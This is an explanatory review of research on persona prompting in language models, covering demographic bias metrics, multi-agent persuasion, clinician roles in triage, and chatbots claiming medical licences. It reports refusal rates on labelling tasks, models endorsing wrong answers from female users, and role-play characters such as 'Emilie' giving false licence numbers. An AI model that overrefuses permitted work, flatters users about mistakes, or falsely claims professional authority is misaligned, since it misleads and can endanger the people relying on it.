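Refusals have become rare in some model families. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 15 personas to 16 open models and counted refusals on three labelling tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with a persona, but also about 75% of the time without one. Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time with a persona, and Qwen2.5 32B never did. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, refusing 13% of the time with a persona and almost never without one. On a pure logic task, refusals averaged only 1.4% across all the models.

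The persona "white" led to nearly as many refusals as "Black". This suggests that the refusals came from safety training triggered by racial words rather than from a stereotype about what Black people can do. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

Accuracy has also become more stable, at least on some tasks. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found only slight differences between demographic personas and the no-persona baseline when recent models labelled hate speech. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs for users of different nationalities, genders and levels of experience. The prompts described the user, not the model. Correctness fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose by 3.4% to 5.7% with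 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for all 18 descriptions. Since every description improved GPT-OSS-120B's results, most of the gain must come from having any description at all, and the bias is the much smaller difference between descriptions.

A persona that names a social group can sharply lower the scores of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when its persona was "from Africa", and Qwen3's fell from 61.7 to 37.9 when its persona was "White". Scores for database and operating-system tasks usually changed by only a few points.

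Cao and colleagues report no repeat runs or significance tests, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in scores is noise. They assigned each persona through a short exchange in which the model agreed to help, but the baseline had no such exchange. All six racial and geographic personas lowered the card-game scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, so the exchange itself may have caused part of the drop. They also interpret the male persona's lower score on household tasks as a stereotype, but GPT-4o-mini's drop appears to amount to three tasks. Scores on that test move in steps of two points, which suggests that it had 50 tasks.

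*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined the people that models invent and found more stereotyping in the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families than in the older GPT-4o. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting GPT models reason before answering cut their score on a test of stereotyped associations from 0.41 to 0.13. Reasoning also lowered the scores of Claude models a lot, but hardly changed those of Gemini and Llama models. Neither result concerns accuracy under a persona, so neither shows whether a 2026 model would make the errors that Gupta and colleagues found.

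### Exam questions, grading and salary advice

The task can determine whether a model appears biased. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B in three ways.

First, the models answered 1,800 MMLU questions in 18 subjects with prompts such as "You are a female". The researchers compared personas within three groups (sex, ethnicity and type of migrant), which gave 720 comparisons. Only five were significant by McNemar's test, and two after correction for multiple comparisons. At a 5% threshold, we would expect up to 36 false positives by chance, so these results show no sign of bias.

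But this test was not very sensitive. With 100 questions per subject, at least six answers must change in the same direction for a difference to be significant under an exact McNemar's test. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not abstain or reason in character. The personas did not include disability or religion, where Gupta and colleagues had found the largest effects.

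Second, the user gave an answer to one of these questions, with or without a line such as "I am a female", and asked whether it was correct. There were more significant differences this time, and all of them went the same way. The models accepted women's answers more often than men's, including when the answers were wrong. (For a pupil, that would mean hearing that a mistake was right.)

Third, the user asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The models answered each prompt 30 times, and 111 of the 400 comparisons between personas (27.8%) were significant. Where the suggestions differed, the models often suggested lower salaries for women than for men, and mostly suggested lower salaries for refugees than for expatriates. When Sorokovikova and colleagues combined traits, the models suggested significantly higher salaries for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic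 refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

These percentages do not show that bias is 40 times as common in salary advice as in exam answers. The salary comparisons repeated the same prompt 30 times, which can make even a small difference statistically significant if the model answers consistently. "Expatriate" may also suggest a different career from "refugee", so the gap between men and women is better evidence of bias. The tests also differed in that the model played the persona in the first, whereas the user had it in the other two. Even so, the contrast shows why developers of an AI careers adviser should not rely on exam scores to show that it treats people equally. Salary suggestions leave more room for patterns in the training text to influence the model because, unlike exam questions, they have no single correct answer that training can teach.

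*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found a similar case in healthcare when it added social descriptions of users to requests to predict harmful drug reactions. A medical version of Llama 3 8B was considerably less accurate for users with postgraduate degrees or private insurance, and more accurate for those with less education or unstable housing. Testing only for harm to disadvantaged groups would have missed this.

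### The Demographic Implicit Fairness score

Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, propose a single number for how much demographic personas affect a model's accuracy. The model answers 1,000 grade-school maths questions as "a helpful American assistant", and again with one added word or phrase, such as "Asian" or "Female". Let s₀ be the number of correct answers with the baseline prompt, and sᵢ the number with persona i. For N personas,

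Bias = (1/N) × Σ |s₀ − sᵢ| / s₀

DIF = 100 × (1 − √Bias)

Suppose a model gets 500 questions right with the baseline and 490, 510 and 480 with three personas. The differences are 2%, 2% and 4% of the baseline, so the average bias is 2.7%. Its square root is 0.163, which gives a DIF score of 83.7. A score of 100 would mean that no persona changed the number of correct answers. The square root spreads out scores near the top, so a score of 90 means an average difference of 1%, and a score of 80 means 4%.

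Yin and Huang tested 21 demographic personas on eight open models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Baseline | Lowest persona | Highest persona | Average difference | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 602 | 590 (Pacific Islander) | 606 (female, male) | 0.7% | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 356 | 351 (straight) | 374 (Asian) | 2.4% | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 207 (Pacific Islander) | 267 (male) | 9.9% | 68.5 |
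| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 (physically disabled) | 307 (straight) | 11.0% | 66.8 |

The smallest model lost almost half its correct answers when assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, so the pattern in ChatGPT-3.5 was not unique to that model. However, the score ignores the sign of each difference, so it counts improvements as bias. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the baseline with 17 of the 21 personas, so its lower score mostly reflects gains. Testing whether a model treats groups unequally would also require comparing the personas with each other.

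Any added word can change some answers, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues found with names and favourite colours. Yin and Huang therefore made control personas from random strings. The demographic words had significantly larger effects than the random strings in four of the eight models, including every model in the table except Llama 3.1 70B.

More accurate models tended to have less bias, which Yin and Huang take as evidence that this bias is partly a failure to ignore irrelevant information. But part of the trend comes from the bias formula, which divides by the baseline score. A difference of ten questions is 3.9% for Mistral 7B and 1.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

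### Response shift and win rate

Conversations have no correct answers to score, so Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, used two other measures. With GPT-4o, they wrote 100 social scenarios in which a character named Alex approaches another named Blake about something such as a work project or an eviction. Five small models played Blake. In half the scenarios, Blake had power over Alex, for example as a supervisor. The prompt specified an identity for both characters, such as a Hispanic Blake and a Caucasian Alex, or for neither.

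The first measure is how far the identities shift the meaning of Blake's reply. Software turns each reply into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding), so that replies with similar meanings have lists pointing in similar directions. If e₁ is the embedding of the reply with identities and e₀ that of the reply without, the cosine distance is

C = 1 − (e₁ · e₀) / (|e₁| |e₀|)

If each embedding had only two numbers, the distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

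The second measure is the win rate. GPT-4o mini compares the two replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the reply with identities scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. GPT-4o mini compares each pair in both orders, and the two scores are averaged, so a win and a draw give 0.75.

Replies shifted least when Blake was middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, centrist or atheist. Tan and Lee infer that the models adopt roughly this identity when the prompt gives none. Replies that shifted less were not always judged better. Atheist Blakes stayed closest to the baseline in four of the five models but had the lowest win rate in all five, while Buddhist Blakes usually shifted most and often had the highest win rate. When Gemma 2 9B played an old Blake speaking to a young Alex, the replies that shifted most included words such as "honey" and "kid", and the judge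 preferred the version without identities each time.

Unequal power made the win rates vary more between identities in all five models, by 10% to 56%. Tan and Lee don't report whether these increases were statistically significant. Human judges agreed only moderately with GPT-4o mini's choices (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45). Neither measure distinguishes stereotypes from accurate imitation. Some older people call younger people "kid", so researchers running a simulation would have to compare how often the model does this with how often real older people do.

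### Judging evidence as a partisan

This question is more pressing for political personas because real people often judge evidence by whether it suits their side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with eight personas drawn from four political and demographic attributes. The models had to tell true news headlines from false ones and interpret numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control. Both tasks came from studies of people.

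People reading numerical evidence may stop at a convenient answer. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned carrying handguns, and in 80 of 100 cities that did not. Crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, but at a lower rate (67% of them, against 80% of those without), so on these figures the ban did not help. Someone who favours the ban might stop at the 200, while someone who opposes it might work out the rates.

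Dash and colleagues found that personas reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%, compared with no persona. Models given political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76% correct, for example. Both figures are the largest effects found, so readers can infer little from them about a typical model. Prompts meant to remove the bias were largely ineffective, as they had been for Gupta and colleagues.

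A simulated voter should make these mistakes about as often as real voters do, and errors in a human-like direction don't show that it does. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with base models and found that the models did not behave as expected from the human results. Models may need a persona to show motivated reasoning at all, and the strength of the effect would still need checking against people.

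### Groups of persona agents

Researchers also put several persona agents together to solve problems or simulate discussions. The agents can then treat one another unequally, even if each performs equally well alone. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, studied this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In one task, pairs of agents worked on 455 graduate-level science questions, starting from opposite answers. In another, one agent tried to change the other's mind about one of 854 claims.

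The researchers wrote both agents' opening statements in advance and changed only the personas. They measured a persona's trustworthiness by how often an agent without a persona adopted its position, and its insistence by how often it refused to adopt the other agent's position. Averaged over models and tasks, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring personas was 6.7 percentage points for trustworthiness and 4.7 for insistence.

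The agents tended to trust men and white people less. When GPT-4o agents debated claims, a white persona persuaded its partner 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 percentage points less often than a persona of any other race. Li and colleagues compare this to public distrust of elites. Alternatively, training against prejudice may have made models reluctant to contradict members of disadvantaged groups. That would also fit the grading test, where models accepted women's wrong answers more readily than men's. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

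Agents were also more likely to agree with a partner who had the same persona, in 11 of 12 combinations of model, task and type of group. Some of these differences were tiny, but on Gemini the rate of agreement in debates was 46% within the same race, compared with 34% across all racial pairs. Larger groups could make the inequality worse. On Gemini, the gap between how often Black agents persuaded a white agent and how often white agents persuaded a Black agent grew from 10 to 27 percentage points as the number of persuaders increased.

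Parts of the setup may have encouraged these results. The agents always knew one another's race or gender, and the prompt again told them to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. In the debates between two agents, the one being persuaded also had to state its position without giving reasons. *From Single to Societal* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that this made the models much easier to persuade. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found a related effect in a different experiment on newer, mostly small models. Agents with an assigned identity changed their position less often than agents without one. This effect was most consistent when the identity was "Black" or "Older" and the model was from the Ministral 3 or Qwen3 family.

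When a team of agents works on a diagnosis, the danger is that the final answer depends on which persona starts with the right answer. With GPT-4o, groups that reached agreement were 10% more accurate when the Black agents started with the correct answer and the white agents with the wrong one than when the researchers swapped the personas. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. On the same kind of science questions, Gemini's gender personas varied by only 2.2 points in accuracy when working alone, but by 10.8 points in trustworthiness.

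## Clinician roles and the balance between over-triage and under-triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is rating it as more urgent. If a model directs a patient who is having a stroke to see a family doctor next week, the patient may never fully recover. If it directs a patient with a cold to hospital, the visit takes up the patient's evening and some of a doctor's time.

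Accuracy counts over-triage and under-triage equally. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an emergency. A model that rates nobody as an emergency is 90% accurate but misses all ten. A model that catches all ten but also sends 20 other patients to hospital is only 80% accurate, yet almost anyone would prefer it. Similarly, in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored below the best models overall but had the lowest under-triage rate, at 5.3%.

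Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent every patient to emergency care would be 50% accurate. The same rule would be 90% accurate if nine in ten cases were emergencies.

How much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral depends on the health system. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, therefore scores models under several sets of penalties. The penalty for a missed emergency is 50 points where hospitals have plenty of room, and the penalty for a needless referral is 8 points where they are nearly full.

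### Risk propensity, risk sensitivity and calibration error

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the main study of clinician roles in triage, uses four measures besides accuracy. The simplest is consistency, which is how often a model's written answer matches the option it gave the highest probability.

Risk propensity is the share of all cases that a model rates as high-urgency, whether or not they are. A model that sends 30 of 100 patients to emergency care has a risk propensity of 0.30.

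Risk sensitivity is the number of over-triage errors divided by the number of under-triage errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each gave 150 answers. ChatGPT-5.5 over-triaged 8 and under-triaged 7, a ratio of 1.14, while Grok 4.1 over-triaged 11 and under-triaged 20, a ratio of 0.55. The ratio doesn't show how many errors there were, since 80 and 70 would also give 1.14. It also depends heavily on the mix of cases. If every case is an emergency, over-triage is impossible and the ratio is zero for any model that makes an error.

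Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. If bin b has n_b of the n answers,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 cases. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, but it gets 45 right (75%), a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60% and it gets 26 right (65%), a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the cases, giving 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Abdullahi and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the permitted answers.

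A model can have a low ECE without being able to distinguish patients who have an emergency from those who don't. If 90% of patients have an emergency, a model that rates every patient as an emergency with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero.

### Emergency roles on stroke cases and routine cases

Abdullahi and colleagues tested four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 (7 to 72 billion parameters) and Google's MedGemma (27 billion), all built for medicine. They used records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) and added 201 routine cases. For each patient, the model had to choose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care.

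Only the system prompt varied. It assigned the model the role of an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse, or a "bold" or "cautious" version of the physician. The two controls were "Helpful Assistant" and no persona.

On the emergency cases, the physician and nurse roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered ECE by a similar amount. The drop in ECE may result from the gain in accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout and its confidence stays the same, getting 20 more answers right out of every 100 lowers its ECE by 20 points.

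On the primary-care cases, the same roles often made the models perform worse. The abstract describes the losses as comparable to the 20-point gains, but the main text reports an accuracy drop of about 10 points. It also reports a drop of about 20 points for some smaller models, but in consistency rather than accuracy.

Abdullahi and colleagues write that the gains and losses offset each other across all cases, leaving a modest net improvement. But stroke patients made up 88% of the cases, so a 20-point gain for them and a 10-point loss for the routine cases would give a net gain of about 16 points. Either the typical gain was well below 20 points, or the averaging gave the few routine cases extra weight.

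The answer format may also have affected the results, because the models had to reply with a single letter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines how multiple-choice formats contribute to apparent triage failures. In that study, a clinician who reviewed 16 cases and could defer the decision did so in six.

### Better recognition or a lower threshold?

Assigning a model the role of emergency physician could raise its accuracy on stroke cases by helping it recognise strokes, or just by making it choose "emergency" more often.

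In an invented example of the second possibility, a model sorts patients into high, middle and low groups by how urgent they seem. It puts 70% of true emergencies in the high group, 25% in the middle and 5% in the low group. For other patients, the shares are 10%, 15% and 75%. Without a role, the model sends only the high group to emergency care. When assigned the role of an emergency physician, it sends the middle group too. The sorting is the same, so the model is no better at telling emergencies from other cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in an emergency department, where 900 have an emergency, and 1,000 in primary care, where 100 do.

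| | Emergency department, no role | Emergency department, physician role | Primary care, no role | Primary care, physician role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 93% | 88% | 77% |
| Risk propensity | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Under-triage errors | 270 | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| Over-triage errors | 10 | 25 | 90 | 225 |
| Risk sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.56 | 3 | 45 |

The clinician role raises accuracy by 21 points in one setting and lowers it by 11 in primary care, which is close to the pattern in *The Persona Paradox*. The role may still be worth keeping in primary care, where it catches 25 more emergencies but makes 135 more needless referrals. If missing an emergency is more than 5.4 times as bad as a needless referral, the role improves triage there despite the lower accuracy.

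The published data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Compared with the controls, medical roles raised risk propensity by up to 0.21 (in the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT) and risk sensitivity by up to 0.76 (in the 70-billion-parameter version). But both measures would also rise if the roles helped the models recognise more real strokes. The fall in accuracy on routine cases is better evidence of a lower threshold, provided that the new errors were mostly over-triage. Abdullahi and colleagues report the ratio between over-triage and under-triage errors but not the counts for each role and setting, which would settle the question. They also did not test a family doctor role, which might do well on routine cases but miss more strokes if roles mainly move the threshold.

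A lower threshold would also explain why doctor roles barely changed medical exam scores in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because the possible answers to most exam questions don't differ in urgency.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, show how to separate a model's ability to recognize urgency from its threshold for recommending emergency care. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage recommendation. The probabilities show how well the model ranks patients by urgency, and comparing them with the recommendations shows its threshold.

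Yamin and colleagues started from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which found that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They could not rerun the tool, but they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used, along with newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. In the main analysis, all of them ranked patients well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from the tool's threshold and not from a lack of medical knowledge.

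The threshold was only part of the explanation, because at the tool's rate of false alarms, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed it to catch more emergencies than it did. Changing a prompt can also reduce one error without increasing the other much. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice to patients, prompting cut Mistral Large 3's under-triage rate from 32.6% to 9.6%, while over-triage rose only from 25.9% to 27.4%. Nearly half of this model's answers seemed incomplete, so the prompt may have helped partly by getting it to the recommendation sooner. A study of clinician roles could apply Yamin and colleagues' method with and without the role, but Abdullahi and colleagues did not do this.

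### "Cautious" does not reliably mean cautious

In Abdullahi and colleagues' experiment, describing a model as a cautious physician, as a developer worried about missed emergencies might do, did not reliably make it rate more cases as emergencies. The largest HuatuoGPT model rated 72% of cases as emergencies when described as cautious and 69% when described as bold, but MedGemma rated 85% when cautious and 87% when bold. In three of the five models, adding either "cautious" or "bold" slightly raised the rate compared with the plain physician role.

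The personas' effect on the ratio of over-triage to under-triage was just as inconsistent. With the largest HuatuoGPT, the cautious version raised the ratio from 0.01 to 0.14, still about seven under-triage errors for every over-triage error. With MedGemma and the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT, the bold version had the higher ratio. If all the suspected stroke patients needed emergency care, the cautious version of the largest model missed at least 18% of them.

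One possible reason is that "cautious" is ambiguous. A doctor can be cautious about missing a stroke, and so send more people to hospital, or cautious about raising a false alarm. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by stating how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If it is R times as bad, the best policy is to refer any patient whose probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + R), which is about 9% for R = 10.

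Yamin and colleagues put such ratios into the prompt in plain language. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, with no increase in needless referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as requested, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded when they could not reason first. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a hospital would have to choose the threshold using its own reviewed cases. Yamin and colleagues did not test the word "cautious" on the same models, but a developer can at least check a model's decisions against a stated ratio.

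### What model judges and clinicians preferred

Abdullahi and colleagues also studied the quality of the models' written reasoning for triage decisions and their replies to 466 risky patient questions, in which the patient claimed to have no access to proper care and to be following a friend's suggestion. GPT-5 and the two largest versions of HuatuoGPT ranked the answers that the models gave in different roles.

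On average, the judges ranked medical roles above the controls for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. For triage reasoning, they preferred medical roles on emergency cases, but the preference weakened or disappeared on routine ones. But they seldom agreed on individual cases. Cohen's kappa for the top-ranked role was between 0 and 0.1, little better than chance. In one exception to the average, the judges found both large HuatuoGPT models more helpful with no persona than as an emergency physician on questions that invited the model to practise medicine without a licence.

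Two of the judges were also models under test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. This bias should matter less when a judge compares its own answers across several roles, because it applies to all of them. Shared gaps in knowledge are a bigger problem, because a judge that lacks the information that a drug is dangerous cannot penalise an answer for recommending it.

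Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced each one. Two were attending physicians with over ten years' experience, one was a recent graduate, and all three co-wrote the paper. For each task they saw 50 pairs on which the model judges had been unanimous, half in favor of the medical role and half in favor of a control. These were unusually clear cases, so the results are weak evidence about typical answers.

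Among judgements made with at least 50% confidence, the clinicians preferred the medical role 77.5% of the time for safety and 59.2% for reasoning. Abdullahi and colleagues take the safety result as support for the model judges. But a clinician who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role in only half of the pairs. The clinicians must therefore have often disagreed with the judges, unless the confidence filter removed mostly pairs where the judges preferred a control. The result is better evidence that clinicians prefer answers written in a medical role than that model judges can replace clinicians.

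The clinicians agreed moderately on safety, with an average kappa of 0.43, but this is based on only 16 answers. The paper gives no kappa for reasoning because 95.9% of responses had low confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the 59.2% preference. If the 95.9% referred to individual judgements, only about six of the 149 would be left, and a preference among six judgements cannot come to 59.2%. It may instead mean that at least one clinician was unsure in 47 of 49 cases. In either case, the clinicians could not reliably say which role reasoned better.

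### Clinician roles in newer general models

Later experiments have used newer, general-purpose models, but none repeats Abdullahi and colleagues' comparison of emergency and routine triage.

Assigning a model a medical specialty seems to change its language more than its decisions. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 real cancer cases that a hospital's panel of specialists had already decided. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 84% of cases as a surgical oncologist, 84% as a medical oncologist and 78% as a radiation oncologist. All three roles recommended the same type of treatment in 72 cases. At least 94% of each role's answers contained that specialty's typical content, but including this content was unrelated to whether GPT-5 agreed with the panel.

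The differences in agreement were not statistically significant, which Stifini and colleagues attribute to real convergence between the roles. But by their own calculations, most comparisons had little power to detect a difference, so a gap of several points could be real. They also had no condition without a role.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a family doctor role. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5-mini, the profiles of 137 primary-care physicians and asked which preventive services they would discuss with a patient. The models' rankings closely matched those of real doctors, with an average correlation of 0.83. But where real doctors were divided, 38% of them prioritized advice on diet, exercise and weight, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors. This study also lacked a no-persona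 condition.

Describing a doctor's priorities has had larger effects than naming a specialty. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro on 28 invented emergency cases. The prompts described a clinician who either was busy or had time, and who put either safety or efficiency first. Four cases contained a trap. In one, a patient had chest pain, and an anti-clotting drug would be dangerous until the doctor had ruled out a tear in the aorta.

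The busy, efficient clinician fell into the trap in all eight runs of these cases, while the other three clinicians avoided it in all 24 of theirs. Yet the busy, efficient clinician ranked the correct diagnosis first in 89% of all its runs, so a test of diagnostic accuracy would have missed most of the danger. The evidence is thin, because it comes from four trap cases run twice per role, and Harada alone wrote the cases and scored the judgement-based results. At least one safety-first role was also meant to emphasise the order of tests and treatments, which is what the traps tested.

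*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that a persona changed how urgently AI agents chose to treat patients. Seven agents discussed 20 published cases of pressure on the spinal cord in the neck, and one agent, the chair, made the decision. For each case, only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one. Nearly all the decisions were still for surgery, so the persona mostly changed whether it would happen immediately or after more tests.

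These prompts nearly dictated the outcome, because they told the autocratic chair to decide quickly and the avoidant chair to prefer not operating. But when Bai and colleagues described only the chair's personality, without mentioning treatment or tests, the autocratic persona still had 57% of its original effect and the avoidant persona had 76%. A smaller test with GPT-5.6 Terra showed a similar pattern.

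Some clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability, but a persona can make that agreement misleading. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases without a persona, compared with 85% to 90% with the autocratic or avoidant persona. But a chair that chose immediate surgery 93% of the time, regardless of the case, would choose it in all three runs 80% of the time. After correcting for chance, Bai and colleagues found no increase in agreement.

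## Chatbots that claim a professional licence

A model in the role of a doctor can mislead a patient even when its advice is correct. False professional authority occurs when a persona leads a user to believe that a qualified, accountable person is answering, and a false claim to hold a licence is the clearest case. Patients can take a medical licence as evidence that a state board has accepted a doctor's qualifications and can suspend or revoke the right to practise, but no board has such power over a chatbot.

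Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a cold to rest and drink plenty of fluids, and adds that it is a licensed physician. The advice would pass a test of clinical accuracy, but the false claim gives the user a reason to trust the next answer, which may be about chest pain, and perhaps a reason not to call a real doctor. The user may also confide things that people normally tell only a doctor. The Daily Herald reports that people have revealed personal information to chatbots without realising that the conversations were not private. In a medical journal commentary, Athni (2026) describes an "illusion of expertise" and notes that scholars dispute whether systems with no accountability or duty to the patient should do the job of medical professionals.

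A chatbot's claim to hold a professional licence can be harmless in openly labelled role play. A nursing student who practises phone calls with a simulation persona playing a doctor knows that the doctor is invented, so an invented licence number adds realism without misleading the student. When a service persona gives such a number, it makes a false statement to someone who may rely on it. On companion and role-play websites, some users may treat a character as fiction while others may ask the same character for help.

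### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. It has more than 20 million monthly users. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, over a character called Emilie. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the conversation that led to the suit.

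A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie from the many results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with it about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote that they felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment. The investigator asked if Emilie could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help. It replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

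Emilie then claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it "actually" was licensed there and mentioned a stint in Philadelphia. It gave its licence number as PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

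The state's legal theory doesn't depend on the chatbot having given bad medical advice, and nothing in this account is obviously bad medicine, since a human doctor might well have thought of depression too. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a current licence, and the medical board can ask a court to stop the conduct without showing that it injured anyone. The state argues that the company broke this law by letting a character that presented itself as a licensed doctor talk to the public. *No AI Law, No Problem*, a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris, points out that the suit relies on a decades-old statute rather than a new AI law.

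Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continues. According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and meant for role play, and that every chat has a prominent disclaimer. The company argues that users who have been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

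Newsday identifies two questions in the case that courts have barely addressed: whether software can practise medicine, as opposed to repeating material from the internet, and whether chatbots fall under the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. That law is hard to apply to Emilie because a user created the character but the company's model generated its replies. In May, Duane Morris noted that no court had ruled on the allegations, and no ruling appears to have been published since.

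### A reporter's test of other sites

Character.AI is not unusual among role-play sites. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, June 2026) describes a test that the news organisation Spotlight PA modelled on the state's investigation. The newsroom listed 10 popular companion and role-play chatbots, drawn from online articles and message boards. On each site it tried, a reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

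Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. On Talkie, a ready-made "Dr. Jenna" with more than 37,000 "connectors" suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave the licence number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

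White doesn't report the number of attempts per site, so the test shows that chatbots can give these replies but not how often they do. Some of the cases are also more likely to deceive users than others. Replika's character at first said that it couldn't give medical advice, and gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who gives that instruction knows that they made the character a doctor, whereas someone who finds Dr. Jenna through a search gave no such instruction and may take the character's popularity as a recommendation.

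The ChatGPT result also applies only to the chatbot as the reporter used it. People can publish custom versions of the chatbot with their own instructions. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, complained to the Daily Herald about "licensed" therapy bots in the ChatGPT store.

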